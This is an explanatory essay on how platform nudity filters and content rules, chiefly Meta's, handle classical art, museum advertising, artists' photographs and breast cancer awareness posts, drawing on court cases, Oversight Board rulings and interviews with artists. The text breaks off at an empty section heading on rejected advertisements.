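# Nudity in classical art, medicine and cultural heritage: how AI filters and content rules treat it

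## What counts as nudity, and how a filter decides

Social networks, image generators and chatbots use software to block sexual images and text. It also blocks Renaissance paintings, Greek statues, photographs that patients take for their doctors, and pictures of people whose customary dress leaves the breasts bare. Sometimes the company's written rules forbid the picture. In other cases the rules allow it but the software blocks it anyway, an error called overblocking. Telling the two apart requires clearly defined terms, because everyday speech uses "nude", "sexual" and "obscene" almost interchangeably.

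### Nudity, sexual content and obscenity

Nudity means visible genitals, buttocks or female nipples, whatever the purpose of the image. Sexual content means images or text that show sexual acts or aim to arouse. Either can occur without the other. Michelangelo's *David* is nude but not sexual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art*, the philosopher of art Hans Maes describes a Nobuyoshi Araki photograph that he calls highly erotic, though it contains no nudity. It is a close-up of a woman's eye, turned ninety degrees so that it suggests genitals. Maes also mentions a 1998 work by Tracey Emin that asks, in pink neon, whether anal sex is legal. The work has a sexual theme but falls outside both definitions, because it shows no nudity or sexual act and isn't meant to arouse. A filter that searches for words would probably still block it.

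Obscenity is a much narrower legal category. It covers sexual material that American law does not protect as free speech, and a court has to find it case by case. Plenty of pornography is legal. Hannah Tager, in a 2019 article for the Center for Art Law, cites a lawyer's view that the authorities now rarely enforce the obscenity statutes. A platform that bans nudity therefore goes far beyond what the law requires. It is free to do so because the First Amendment restrains the government, and users accept a private company's terms when they open an account.

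Whether a naked body counts as art or pornography often depends on things outside the picture. In *Nudity and Framing* (2001), the sociologist Beth Eck studied how viewers classify images of nudes. Eck's categories are art, pornography, information, and a fourth for ambiguous pictures that fit none of these cleanly. According to Eck, viewers have to deal with an ambiguous image somehow, and they may settle on one reading just to reduce the ambiguity.

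How people judge nudity depends a lot on context, meaning who shows it, to whom, where and for what purpose. These facts may not be visible in the image itself. Someone who sees a nude on a museum wall or in an anatomy textbook knows the context before looking at the body, but a file that arrives on a server comes with much less of it. People can also fake context. Publishers of French postcards once sold sexualized pictures of nude women from non-Western cultures and escaped the law because the pictures passed as ethnography.

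Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between art and pornography lies in the works themselves. Jerrold Levinson argues that nothing can succeed as both at once, because they call for incompatible responses. Erotic art is meant to make the viewer attend to form and medium, and so to how the artist has handled the subject. Pornography is meant to arouse and bring release, which requires the viewer to look past the picture to the person in it. Maes replies that a maker can aim at incompatible responses, as long as they need not come from the same audience at the same moment. His *Who Says Pornography Can't Be Art?* also examines the usual ways of drawing the line, by explicitness, moral status, artistic quality or the response a work calls for, and grants that they separate Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* from *Hustler* magazine. Other cases are less clear. Some feminist pornography is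 original and carefully made, with real interest in its characters, while Petrarch's sonnets to Laura, which everybody counts as art, present a woman as an object to possess.

The dispute matters for filters whichever side is right. Levinson's test depends on what a maker aims at and how a viewer attends to the picture, while Eaton (2018), in *‘A Lady on the Street but a Freak in the Bed’*, looks for the distinction in the function that erotic images had in sixteenth-century Italy. None of these is a property of the pixels, yet anyone measuring a filter's mistakes has to label the pictures first. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, counted every artistic nude in their test as safe and every picture from a set of pornographic Reddit forums as unsafe, and conceded that any such criterion oversimplifies. People can therefore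 disagree about whether a filter made an error on a picture in Maes's grey area.

American courts had to settle such cases, and they built context into their test for obscenity. Until the 1930s they followed the English *Hicklin* standard of 1868, which asked whether material tended to corrupt people open to immoral influence. In 1934, in the case about James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a federal appeals court considered the effect of the publication as a whole. Under the present test, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. An average person, applying community standards, must find that the work "taken as a whole" appeals to a prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The work must show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. And the work as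 a whole must lack "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". What counts as the whole is open to argument. When Cincinnati prosecuted the Contemporary Arts Center in 1990 over seven photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, the defense wanted the court to consider his entire career; the jury acquitted. The Center for Art Law article suggests extending the idea to Instagram, so that moderators would weigh an artist's whole account before removing an image.

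### From upload to decision

A jury has days, and witnesses. A filter has a fraction of a second and, usually, one file.

A social network typically starts by computing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture, and it immediately blocks any picture whose fingerprint matches that of a known illegal image. A program called a nudity classifier then gives each remaining picture a score, say between 0 and 1, for being sexual or "not safe for work". It bases the score on surface features measurable in the picture itself, such as the area of bare skin. The software flags any picture that scores above a threshold the company has chosen in advance.

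Platforms handle flagged pictures in different ways. A common arrangement uses two thresholds. The software automatically removes pictures that score above the upper threshold and sends those that score between the two to a human reviewer. The reviewer applies the written rules, including any exemptions, which allow otherwise forbidden nudity for a stated reason. Meta, for instance, exempts paintings and sculptures. Pictures below the lower threshold appear online, though other users can still report them. Someone whose picture is removed can appeal, and a person may then look at it for the first time. By 2019, Facebook used a similar process for intimate images posted without the subject's consent. A program trained on confirmed cases flagged nude or nearly nude pictures, and a specially trained employee then reviewed them.

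AI systems that generate pictures or text can use a prompt filter to check the user's request before the model produces anything, and an output filter to check the finished image or text before the user sees it. Ordinarily, no person reviews these decisions. A user who is refused can reword the request or give up.

Outsiders can observe very little of how platforms' filters decide. Riccio and colleagues note that the platforms' classifiers are proprietary and are part of workflows that involve people, so independent researchers have to test publicly available models as stand-ins.

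### What the threshold trades

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an allowed image or request that the filter flags as forbidden, and the false positive rate is the share of all allowed items that it flags. A miss is a forbidden item that the filter lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold for flagging produces more false positives and fewer misses, and raising it does the opposite.

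When few pictures break the rules, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day and 10,000 of them break its rules. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95 percent of those, or 9,500, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990,000, or 19,800. About two out of three flags are then wrong. If the company raises the threshold until the false positive rate drops to 0.5 percent, the classifier wrongly flags only 4,950 pictures. But if the catch rate also falls to 80 percent, 2,000 forbidden pictures go online each day instead of 500.

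The overall false positive rate also doesn't show which kinds of images are wrongly flagged. Landscapes and birthday cakes score near zero, so a filter with any sensible threshold lets them through. A marble Aphrodite scores close to the threshold, so a platform with an overall false positive rate of 2 percent may have a far higher rate for nude art.

A better classifier can flag less art and catch more pornography at the same time, which no change of threshold can do. Riccio and colleagues compared models on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures. Private Detector, a model from the dating app Bumble, flagged only 7.4 percent of the art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. OpenNSFW2 caught 94.7 percent of the pornography but flagged 35.8 percent of the art. NudeNet did better than OpenNSFW2 on both measures, catching 95.8 percent of the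 pornography and flagging 8.0 percent of the art. These models have different training data, so they differ in more than their thresholds. Some overblocking results from trying to catch more pornography, and some results from using a worse model.

A company can set its removal threshold by treating the filter's score as the probability *p* that a picture breaks the rules. Let *M* be the harm to the company from a miss and *F* the harm from a wrongful removal. The average harm is *p* × *M* if the picture stays up and (1 − *p*) × *F* if it is removed, so removal is better for the company whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If a miss is twenty times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1/21, just under 5 percent, and the company will remove pictures that are about 95 percent likely to be fine. Real scores are often poor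 estimates of probability, and companies do not publish their values for *F* and *M*. Still, the formula shows that a company can overblock heavily without any confusion about art if it considers a miss much worse than a wrongful removal.

### Why companies err on the strict side

Much of *M* comes from facts that a picture doesn't show. Facebook's policy, as the Center for Art Law quoted it in 2019, gave two reasons for restricting nudity: some users may be sensitive to it, and removing sexual imagery by default keeps out images of minors and images shared without the subject's consent. The second reason is stronger. Neither a classifier nor a reviewer can tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to its publication, or whether she is seventeen or nineteen. A blanket rule against nudity avoids the need to know, but it also removes images of consenting adults. This reasoning applies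 much less to a painting four centuries old, which is one reason platforms exempt paintings.

The law also leaves little room for context when an image shows a minor. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban sexual images of children without first finding them obscene, so a platform can't rely much on the serious value that protects a novel or an exhibition of adult nudes. A separate federal statute on obscene images of child abuse expressly covers drawings, sculptures and paintings.

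American law also treats the two errors unequally. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most liability for what users post and lets them remove what they like, so an artist whose work a platform removes by mistake seldom has a claim. The Take It Down Act of 2025 increased the imbalance. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from a person who appears in them without consent, and a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable.

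Commercial partners also push platforms toward stricter rules. Advertisers do not want their brands next to pornography, and Apple bars overtly sexual apps from its App Store. For a service used mainly on phones, losing its app is a much greater threat than complaints from a few painters. In November 2018 Apple removed the app of the blogging site Tumblr after child sexual abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. The next month Tumblr banned nearly all adult content.

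Age-check laws have recently given companies another reason to keep nudity off their services. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A month later, the UK's Online Safety Act began requiring services that allow pornography to check users' ages by a "highly effective" method. Australian industry codes introduced similar duties in March 2026, including for some AI chatbots. A company can comply by checking ages or by keeping the material out, and keeping it out is cheaper for services that were never about nudity. As written, the Texas law should not affect museums, because its definition of harmful material follows *Miller*, including the clause on serious value. But a company that relies on a nudity score to stay clear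 of the law is not measuring that value.

A wrongful removal mostly harms the user rather than the platform. The painter Kit King told the Center for Art Law that Facebook and Instagram had removed every post promoting one of King's solo exhibitions and temporarily banned the account, and that nobody came to the show. King lost eight months of work and the thousands of dollars spent shipping the paintings abroad. Winning an appeal after an exhibition has closed does not undo such losses.

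## Museums, paintings and statues on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook and Instagram have removed works far better known than King's, including a painting from the Musée d'Orsay and a figurine about 30,000 years old. Meta, which owns both platforms and was called Facebook until 2021, does not publish how many museum posts its filters block. The known cases are those that a museum, a tourist board or an angry user took to the press or to court, so they show what kinds of errors happen but very little about how often.

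### Removals from 2011 to 2021

In 2011 Facebook suspended the account of Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a French schoolteacher who had posted a photograph of Gustave Courbet's *The Origin of the World* (1866). The painting shows the torso, spread legs and vulva of a reclining woman. Durand-Baïssas sued for €20,000 and complained that Facebook was treating a painter shown at the Musée d'Orsay as a pornographer. Facebook argued that its terms of service required all such disputes to be heard in California. The Paris high court rejected this argument in 2015, and the appeal court did the same in 2016, according to the press reports in AI Incident Database's *Incident 284*.

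In 2018, the high court ruled on the suspension itself. It found Facebook at fault, but only for closing the account without notice, according to *Censored, from the Archives*, a timeline by Don't Delete Art, a campaign for artists' freedom online. The court awarded no damages and did not decide whether removing a Courbet was censorship. The two sides settled in 2019, eight years after the post, and an undisclosed sum went to a French street art association.

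In late 2017 Facebook removed a picture that the Italian arts activist Laura Ghianda had posted of the *Venus of Willendorf*, a small limestone figure of a woman with large breasts. The Natural History Museum in Vienna, which displays the figurine, protested that nobody should ban an archaeological object for nudity. Facebook apologized, restored the picture and explained that its rules make an exception for statues, so the removal was a case of overblocking.

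Several other cases concern advertisements, which Facebook reviews under separate rules. In 2017 it stopped the Australian auction house Mossgreen from advertising Charles Blackman's *Women Lovers*, a painting of two nude women resting on a bed. In 2018 it removed ads by the Flemish tourist board that showed paintings by Peter Paul Rubens, and the board responded with an open letter against "cultural censorship". One of those ads used *The Descent from the Cross*, in which mourners lower the dead Christ, who wears a loincloth. The painting shows no genitals, buttocks or female nipples, but it does show a good deal of bare skin, which may have triggered the removal.

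The same year, Facebook blocked the Montreal Museum of Fine Arts from advertising its big summer exhibition with Picasso nudes. People are unlikely to mistake a Picasso for a photograph, so confusion about the medium probably doesn't explain the block. After the press reported it, the museum said it was pleased that Facebook was reviewing its nudity policy.

Vienna's museums had the most complaints about Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the Leopold Museum made a short video for its twentieth anniversary featuring Koloman Moser's *Liebespaar* ("Lovers", about 1913), a painting of a nude couple embracing. Facebook and Instagram rejected the video as potentially pornographic. That year the Vienna tourist board opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription service used mostly for sexually explicit pictures, and showed the *Venus of Willendorf* and other nudes there without trouble. The campaign,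 which the board called "Vienna strips on OnlyFans", was both a protest and tourist advertising, and it brought the city far more press coverage than a few approved Facebook ads would have.

### The exemption for real-world art

In March 2015, Facebook published a rule allowing "photographs of paintings, sculptures, and other art that depicts nude figures", although Don't Delete Art and the Center for Art Law both date the exemption to 2018 and connect it with the Courbet lawsuit. If the exemption began in 2015, it was nearly three years old when Facebook removed the *Venus of Willendorf*, which suggests that a better rule did not by itself fix enforcement.

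As of late November 2026, Meta's rule for posts, *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, allows "real-world art that depicts nudity", with photographs of paintings and sculptures as the examples. If a work shows genitals, an anus, a close-up of buttocks or female nipples, and the nudity is the focus of the image, Meta shows it only to users aged 18 and older and adds a warning label. Art that depicts sexual acts is also for adults only. Art that depicts bestiality, which would include the many paintings of Leda and the swan, can stay up for adults if the user shares it neutrally or in condemnation and the figures aren't real.

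Meta could therefore show the Courbet to adults today, behind a label. It's less clear how the rule applies to Michelangelo's *David*, whose genitals are visible. A reviewer has to decide whether nudity is the "focus" of a photograph of the whole statue, and the rule includes no test for that.

The policy's change log, which keeps earlier versions without dates, shows that the exemption for art narrowed as Meta spelled it out. In older versions, the age limit on art applied only to depictions of sexual activity. A later revision, which Meta said would bring "stricter guidelines for content that is shown to minors", extended the limit to plain nudes. The rules tightened more for digital art. The oldest versions forbid images of "real nude adults", while the newer ones forbid both photorealistic and digital imagery. Meta now accepts a nude painted on canvas but not one painted on a tablet,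 even if the two look the same on a phone.

Most of Meta's other exemptions depend on why someone shares an image or what it shows. A photograph of a bare breast may stay up if it shows breastfeeding or an act of protest, and there is a separate exemption for health. Photographs of nude victims of war crimes or famine may also stay up, but only adults can see them. The art exemption instead depends on the medium. Meta accepts paint and stone as evidence of an artistic purpose, but not photography.

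### A photograph, a photorealistic painting and an AI image

An artist's photograph of a nude model falls under the ban if it shows genitals or female nipples, and no clause exempts it for being art. Covering the nipples has not always been enough to keep a photograph online. When Instagram removed a picture by the photographer Yumna Al-Arashi, the artist hid every visible nipple and posted it again with a direct appeal to the company. The second version collected more than 6,000 likes, and Instagram removed it the next day, according to Index on Censorship's *Shedding skin* (2020). Instagram also treated Al-Arashi as a repeat offender and temporarily withdrew the photographer's access to paid partnership tools. Under the current wording, adults may see an otherwise banned photograph if a digital overlay hides the nipples, but a photograph with genitals hidden the same way is still banned.

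Meta sometimes exempts a photograph for its artistic purpose. In August 2021 Instagram removed the poster for Pedro Almodóvar's film *Parallel Mothers*, a black-and-white photograph of a lactating nipple that the designer Javier Jaén had arranged to look like a weeping eye. After a public outcry, Instagram restored it and said it makes exceptions when there is "clear artistic context". The written rule contains no such exception for photographs. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that lesser-known artists have found that context hard to establish, and in 2023 Don't Delete Art complained that Meta had still not explained how a photograph could show it. In practice, a photograph seems much more likely to be exempted if newspapers are already writing about it.

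The rule allows photorealistic paintings of nudes, but software or a hurried reviewer may mistake them for photographs. King paints in this style and covered the nudes with black bars and blurring before posting them, but the platforms still removed them. Betty Tompkins makes photorealistic paintings of sexual intercourse. In April 2019 Instagram deactivated Tompkins's account over a photograph of *Fuck Painting #1* (1969), which belongs to the Centre Pompidou, and restored it after Tompkins and many followers complained. French customs had already seized Tompkins's work in 1973, before such software existed.

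A third painter, Mia Boulukos, asked friends and strangers for nude selfies and copied them in oil and acrylic. The Center for Art Law reported that by 2019 Instagram had not removed any of these paintings, although it would not have allowed the selfies. It did restrict the hashtag #sendnudes, which Boulukos used to market the paintings. Her case shows how arbitrary a distinction based on medium can be, since the people, their poses and their consent were the same in both versions.

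Meta forbids AI-generated nudes in any style, so a generated imitation of a Rubens nude gets no exemption. But if an artist copies that image onto canvas by hand and photographs the painting, the rule appears to allow the photograph, even though the artist's purpose is the same.

 

The strongest argument for Meta's rule is that an image's medium, though a weak guide to its purpose, is a better guide to consent. Concerns about consent and age apply to photographs, and to AI images that use a real person's face, but seldom to painted figures. Reviewers in Oslo and Manila can also apply a rule about medium in the same way, whereas a rule about purpose would require Meta's more than 15,000 reviewers to decide which unknown photographers are artists, when anyone can call a picture art. Facebook made a similar argument in 2016, after it removed Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm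 attack in Vietnam, which Norway's prime minister had posted. It said it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one case and not in others, but it later restored the picture.

The consent argument has a weakness, because Meta has a separate rule against sexualized images that degrade a real person, and it covers drawings as well as edited photographs. In Meta's *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), the company removed two explicit AI-made images under that rule, and only one of them also under the nudity rule. So it can act against fake nudes of real people without forbidding every AI-generated nude. But the narrower rule requires somebody to recognize the victim, which is easy with a celebrity and much harder with a private person. The blanket ban protects people whom no reviewer would recognize, but it also restricts photographers and digital artists.

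### Stricter rules for advertisements

Museums face stricter rules for ads than for posts. Under Meta's advertising standard, which is also called *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, ads can't depict nudity "even where otherwise permitted" by the rule for posts. As of October 2026, the standard's introduction still mentions "certain exceptions in ads related to art and health", but its detailed list has no exception for art. The list does have one for female nipples in medical, health or breastfeeding contexts, in ads aimed at adults.

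The rule was a little clearer in the spring of 2024, when Meta illustrated it with sample pictures. Meta marked a nude statue as compliant and a picture with "artistic implied nudity" as non-compliant, so an advertiser could infer that statues were safe and other media were risky. The 2026 text doesn't make clear whether the statue would still pass. The review that the Montreal museum welcomed in 2018 has not produced a written exemption that would cover a Picasso.

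Museums depend on ads because ordinary posts mainly reach people who already follow them, and exhibitions have to attract people who don't. Meta is stricter with ads because the people who see them, unlike the Leopold Museum's followers, haven't chosen to see Egon Schiele's nudes. Meta's stated reason is that ads reach people from many countries with "varying cultural sensitivities". In *When It Comes to Ads, We're Cautious*, Joel Jones, a company vice president, defended this caution after *The New York Times* questioned nine decisions that seemed to treat women's bodies more harshly than men's. He maintained that most of the nine were correct, but conceded that the company had wrongly rejected a picture of a woman reading and another of a woman's bare back, and had wrongly approved one of a man's abdomen.

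The cultural argument is less convincing because advertisers can choose their audience. Meta already relies on this for breastfeeding ads, which should go only to adults. It could do the same for a museum that advertises a Rubens nude to adults in Antwerp. Currently, a museum whose ad is rejected can edit it, make a new one or ask for another review, as Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* explains. For most museums, the practical answer is to choose a painting without nudity.

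### What fourteen artists described

Unlike museums, most artists can't get a story into the newspapers. For *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) interviewed 14 visual artists whose nude work had been removed or hidden by platforms. Most worked in photography, painting or multimedia, and they had ties to nine countries, mainly Western ones. The interviews were unpaid and lasted about an hour each, by video call. Riccio then sorted the transcripts into 55 themes, without a framework fixed in advance, and discussed them with the co-authors.

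Riccio (2025), in *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that gives the study in full, reports that eight of the 14 artists came through Don't Delete Art, and two more were included because they had complained in public. Because these artists had a grievance, the interviews can't show how common the harms are. They also reveal little about how the filters work. All but one of the artists said they didn't understand why platforms had removed their pictures, and five suspected that hostile users were reporting them. Some thought that the platforms treat gay couples or Black women more harshly, which the study couldn't check. The interviews do record well what the artists lost and what they changed afterward.

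The most direct loss was income. One photographer said, "Instagram was my way of doing business and I had to stop." Another artist, whom Instagram had temporarily blocked, was most afraid of losing the followers who wrote in because they recognized themselves in the pictures. Some artists also said they had lost residencies or prizes because the organizers could not promote nude work online. Counts of removed posts would miss these losses, because the work may never have been posted.

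More than half of the artists had given up part of their practice to avoid removal. Some switched from photography to another medium, and some from full figures to portraits. A painter who had moved away from the nude said, "It's like the media is inside my mind now." Others blurred or cropped their pictures, and four of them complained that this ruined the work. Half had used the restrictions in their art, for example by finding inventive ways to cover a body, though most refused to see this as a point in favor of censorship.

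Another tactic was to post teasers on Instagram and send people to Patreon or OnlyFans for the full pictures. Two artists disliked this because viewers would assume that anything on those sites was sexual. Vienna's museums could treat their move to OnlyFans as a joke because nobody would assume that the Natural History Museum was publishing pornography, but a young photographer with no reputation can't count on that.

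The artists proposed roughly two kinds of remedy. Some remedies would keep the rules but improve the procedure, with clearer guidelines, an explanation for each removal, and appeals to a human. Others would give the platform more context. Users could opt in to seeing nudity, so the platform would know which viewers accept it, or Instagram could verify artists who have trained, published or exhibited, and give them more freedom and faster appeals.

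Verification is the more contentious idea. It would let reviewers know who is posting a picture, which they can't tell from the picture itself, and spare them from having to define art. But it would favor people who already have a career. The photographer who proposed it didn't want to share a category with "a 20-years-old kid that is just taking naked pictures for fun", though many photographers started that way. Neither verification nor an opt-in would establish that the model had consented, although an opt-in would address Meta's concern about users who are sensitive to nudity.

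### The Don't Delete Art campaign

Don't Delete Art grew out of a protest in New York. In 2019 the National Coalition Against Censorship, an American free-speech group, and the photographer Spencer Tunick gathered 125 nude people outside Facebook's offices. The protesters covered their nipples and genitals with large photographs of male nipples, which Facebook allows. Three days later the company agreed to convene artists, curators and its own staff to discuss photographic nudity. The coalition then brought together several human rights and artists' groups, and they founded Don't Delete Art in 2020.

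The campaign published a manifesto in February 2023. According to The Art Newspaper (2023), the signatories want platforms to reconsider their restrictions on art, review alleged violations, provide better notices and appeals, and give artists a say in how the rules are written and enforced. The journalist Elaine Velie reported that four organizers handed out stickers at New York museums that June and ended the day at Meta's office, where they hoped to deliver the manifesto with 2,172 signatures. PEN America reported support from more than 89 countries (*Artist Coalition Day of Action 6/15 in New York City*).

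The manifesto relies on the Santa Clara Principles for notices and appeals. Digital rights specialists drew up these content moderation standards in 2018. Under them, companies should tell users what they removed and why, offer a real appeal, and publish numbers. No artist took part in writing the principles, according to Hyperallergic's *The Future of Art Censorship Is Being Decided Without Artists*, which attributes this to the art world's own inattention.

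Meta has met some of these modest demands. In 2022 Instagram introduced an "Account Status" page, where users can see whether past violations put their account at risk, and made appeals easier. It kept its ban on photographic nudes. Easier appeals help King and Tompkins, whose paintings the rule allows, because a human reviewer can reverse a mistaken removal. But a reviewer who followed the rule would remove Al-Arashi's original photograph again.

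Artists also can't appeal some penalties. Instagram can leave a post up but stop recommending it, so hardly anyone except existing followers sees it. One of the 14 artists called this a "purgatory". In 2023 Don't Delete Art was still complaining that artists could not appeal when Instagram limited their reach through hashtags.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would moderate less. Meta admitted to "over-enforcing our rules" and said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. For most other violations it would wait for users to report a post. Hyperallergic's *How Will Meta's New Content Policy Affect Artists?* acknowledged that this could help artists by reducing the automatic demotions that had hidden their work. But the writer, an editor at Don't Delete Art, was skeptical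 because Meta had not said whether nudity counted as a severe violation and had made the change without its usual consultation of outside groups.

Five of the interviewed artists believed that hostile users were behind some removals. If they were right, a system that relies on user reports gives those users more influence.

The article showed recent works that Instagram had made harder to find, including a 2023 picture from Jarid Blue's *Light Bath* series and *body landscape 2 return* (2024), a digital painting by Nanette Consovoy, whose whole account lost visibility. Some artists had begun moving to other platforms. On the museum side, the article still counted Vienna's OnlyFans account among the projects protesting against Meta's gatekeeping.

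The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons for removals and to handle complaints, an advantage that the manifesto's signatories outside the EU lack. Zuckerberg has described such European regulation as censorship. The human rights organization Article 19 disagreed, telling Hyperallergic that the act governs how platforms moderate, not what people may say. An artist in Antwerp is therefore entitled to an explanation, but it may simply be that the picture is a photograph, which Meta's rules still treated as sufficient reason for removal in the autumn of 2026.

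## Medical photographs: a breast cancer post and a father's pictures for a doctor

Meta's exemption for art mostly requires software to tell marble from skin, which it can learn to do. The exemption for health is harder to apply because a photograph of a breast may look the same in a cancer leaflet and on a pornographic site. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms, and Meta's software removed them although the rules allowed them.

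The removal led to the first ruling on nudity by the Oversight Board, an outside body that Facebook set up to hear appeals against its moderation. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its policy recommendations.

### The ruling on the Brazilian post

The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, published in January 2021, describes the post as a single picture in pink, the color of the "Pink October" awareness campaign. A Portuguese title in the picture explained its purpose. Below the title were eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of the frame or covered by a hand. The user wrote no caption, so only the picture itself showed the post's purpose. A nudity classifier detected and removed the post before any person had reviewed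 it.

The user appealed to Facebook without success, then appealed to the Board. It is unclear whether a person ever read the first appeal, since Facebook had said that the pandemic had reduced its review capacity and that not every appeal would reach a human. Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board had picked the case, and restored the post in early December, more than a month after Pink October had ended.

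Nobody disputed that the removal was an error. Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied to Instagram, allowed female nipples in several situations, including "breast cancer awareness". But a user could hardly have known this, because Instagram had its own Community Guidelines and quoted only those in the removal notice. The short version of the guidelines prohibited nudity. The long version allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The Board therefore held that the rules were not clear enough to justify a restriction on speech under international human rights standards.

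The Board also found the removal disproportionate. It accepted that Facebook needs software to find forbidden images and may have to remove some of them at once, such as images of child abuse or intimate pictures posted without consent. But separate rules already covered both, and the exceptions for adult nudity did not apply to them. The Board wanted Facebook to use those rules when it was acting against those harms, and to tell the user so, instead of enforcing the nudity rule too broadly. This is good advice when there is some sign of abuse, but it helps less when a picture gives no clue about consent.

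The Board's equality argument rests on Facebook's rule restricting female nipples but not male ones. If a classifier makes mistakes in enforcing that rule, most of them will affect women. In this case the mistakes also affected women's health, because Brazil depends on awareness campaigns for early diagnosis. The Board had no count of wrongful removals by sex, so it inferred the unequal effect from the wording of the rule. For breasts the inference is hard to dispute, since a photograph of a man's chest never needs the exemption.

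### Was the case moot?

Facebook had publicly welcomed the review. In *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), the company announced that it had restored the post and would follow the Board's decision. In its filings, however, it asked the Board not to hear the case. The Board's charter refers to people who "disagree with the outcome" of a decision, and Facebook argued that no disagreement remained. It also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether software or a person had made the decision.

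The Oversight Board replied that the charter requires a disagreement only at the point when the user runs out of appeals inside the company. It added that the user was owed an explanation, having missed the whole campaign month, which restoring the post could not undo, and that a ruling would commit Facebook to act on identical posts in a similar context.

The most important reason was the Board's independence. If Facebook could end a case by reversing its decision, it could keep any embarrassing mistake away from the Board, which would then hear only cases where the company thought it was right. The Board would see almost no cases of overblocking, because a company usually gives in when someone shows it that its software has broken the company's own rules. The Board later introduced short "summary decisions" for cases where the company has already reversed itself.

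### Meta's fix and what the figure leaves open

The Board blamed the removal on the software's failure to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. Meta denied this in its February 2021 reply, included in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said its model does take account of text on images, but it couldn't set the model to ignore everything with the words "breast cancer" because people also write them on forbidden pictures to get past the filter. Meta attributed the error to the model having few awareness posts to learn from, since these are very rare on Instagram compared with posts that break the nudity rule.

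Outsiders can't check which account is right. The company knows its own model better than the Board does, and its explanation is plausible. But the company later improved its text detection, which suggests the Board was at least partly right.

Some of the Board's recommendations did much better than others:

| What the Board recommended | How the company responded |
|---|---|
| Improve the detection of text on images | Agreed, and introduced the change in July 2021 |
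| Mention breast cancer awareness in Instagram's guidelines | Rewrote the guideline to include it |
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person | Promised to study the idea, then declined |
| Check a representative sample of automated removals for errors | Said it already did this, but published no evidence |
| Tell users when software made the decision | Promised to test the effect of doing so |
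| Publish the number of automated removals and the share reversed | Said it needed more time |

The company defended its automation by saying that it typically lets software remove posts only when the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. Even if that is true on average, it may not help a cancer charity. If one nude picture in a thousand is about breast cancer, a model could get every one of those wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, while a person who reads Portuguese would get nearly all of them right.

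Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, between February 25 and March 27, 2023, the new text detection helped send to human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed automatically. The change passed these cases to people rather than making the software better at judging them.

The figure shows that the Brazilian case was not a one-off. If traffic was similar in 2020, the old system was removing thousands of posts a month that the new one sends to reviewers. But the figure doesn't show how many of the 2,500 posts were genuine. Some were probably pornography with "breast cancer" written on it, which reviewers would have removed anyway. It also doesn't show how many awareness posts the software still removed without review. The fix worked very well if the software wrongly removed another 100 that month, but barely mattered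 if it wrongly removed 20,000. Measuring its effect would require the total number of awareness posts and the share wrongly removed. The audit that the Board recommended could have supplied an estimate of the errors.

### Removals after the fix

Later cases show that errors continued, though again not how often. In December 2023 the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* dealt with an animated video that taught women in Spain to examine their breasts. Facebook removed the video after it had been up for nine years and fewer than 500 people had seen it. At the time the rule forbade images of "real nude adults", so an animated breast arguably didn't need the health exemption.

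Men's health posts had the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics* (June 2024) concerned drawings a British cancer survivor posted in 2019 and Facebook removed five years later. In both cases Meta reversed the removal once the Board asked, and the Board could not find out why the company had acted on such old posts. The improved text detection may not have covered either post, because Meta described it as a change to how Instagram recognizes breast cancer content. Both posts were on Facebook, and one was about testicular cancer.

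Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) covers fifteen Facebook and Instagram posts that the company had removed in error, including drawings of symptoms, pictures of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal accounts of treatment.

In November 2026 the British charity Breast Cancer Now was collecting signatures for an open letter to Meta. Breast Cancer Now's *Add your name* says that in October, six years after the Brazilian post, Meta deleted the charity's posts or hid them behind a "sensitive content" screen. According to the letter, the same happened to other breast cancer charities and to supporters who shared Breast Cancer Now's messages. The charity acknowledges that Meta's nudity policy allows breast awareness content, and asks Meta to "enforce it sensibly" rather than write a new rule. It also wants Meta to stop putting screens over educational nudity. A screen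 can defeat the purpose of a post meant to reach people who aren't looking for it. The letter says about two thirds of breast cancers are found by people checking themselves, and fewer than half of British women check regularly.

### Rejected advertisements

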